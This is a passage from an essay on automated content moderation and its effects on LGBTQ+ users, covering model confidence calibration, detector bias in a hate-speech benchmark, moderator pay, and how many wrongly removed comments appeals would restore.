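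This arrangement works only if the model reports lower confidence when it is wrong. Wang and Song found that GLM and DeepSeek usually did, but MiniMax reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors. A platform that used MiniMax and reviewed only low-confidence decisions would miss most of the model's mistakes.

Review also takes more work if the first model is biased. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on text written by LLMs. Among the texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, including "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." Reviewers would have had to read 595 texts to find the 87 hateful ones. To reduce this kind of workload, Meta has used LLMs to remove posts from the review queue when they classify them with high confidence as breaking no rule. That could help LGBTQ+ users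 if the LLM clears harmless posts that an older classifier flagged.

*Lost in Moderation* cites research on outsourced moderators who face severe mental health problems while earning as little as $1.80 an hour. Better-paid reviewers who had enough time and knew queer communities would make fewer mistakes but cost much more.

Appeals require fewer reviews because people look only at the removals that authors dispute. But if few authors appeal, most mistakes remain. The borderline policy wrongly affects 57 authors. If a quarter of them appeal and reviewers decide 90% of those cases correctly, the platform would restore about 13 comments and leave 44 down. A comment restored after three days has also missed most of its readers.

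Falling appeal numbers are hard to interpret. Meta reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts in early 2025, when it was also removing less. The drop could mean fewer mistakes, but the report doesn't give the share of appeals that succeeded. Breaking that share down by the subject of the post would show whether appeals on LGBTQ+ content succeed more often than others.
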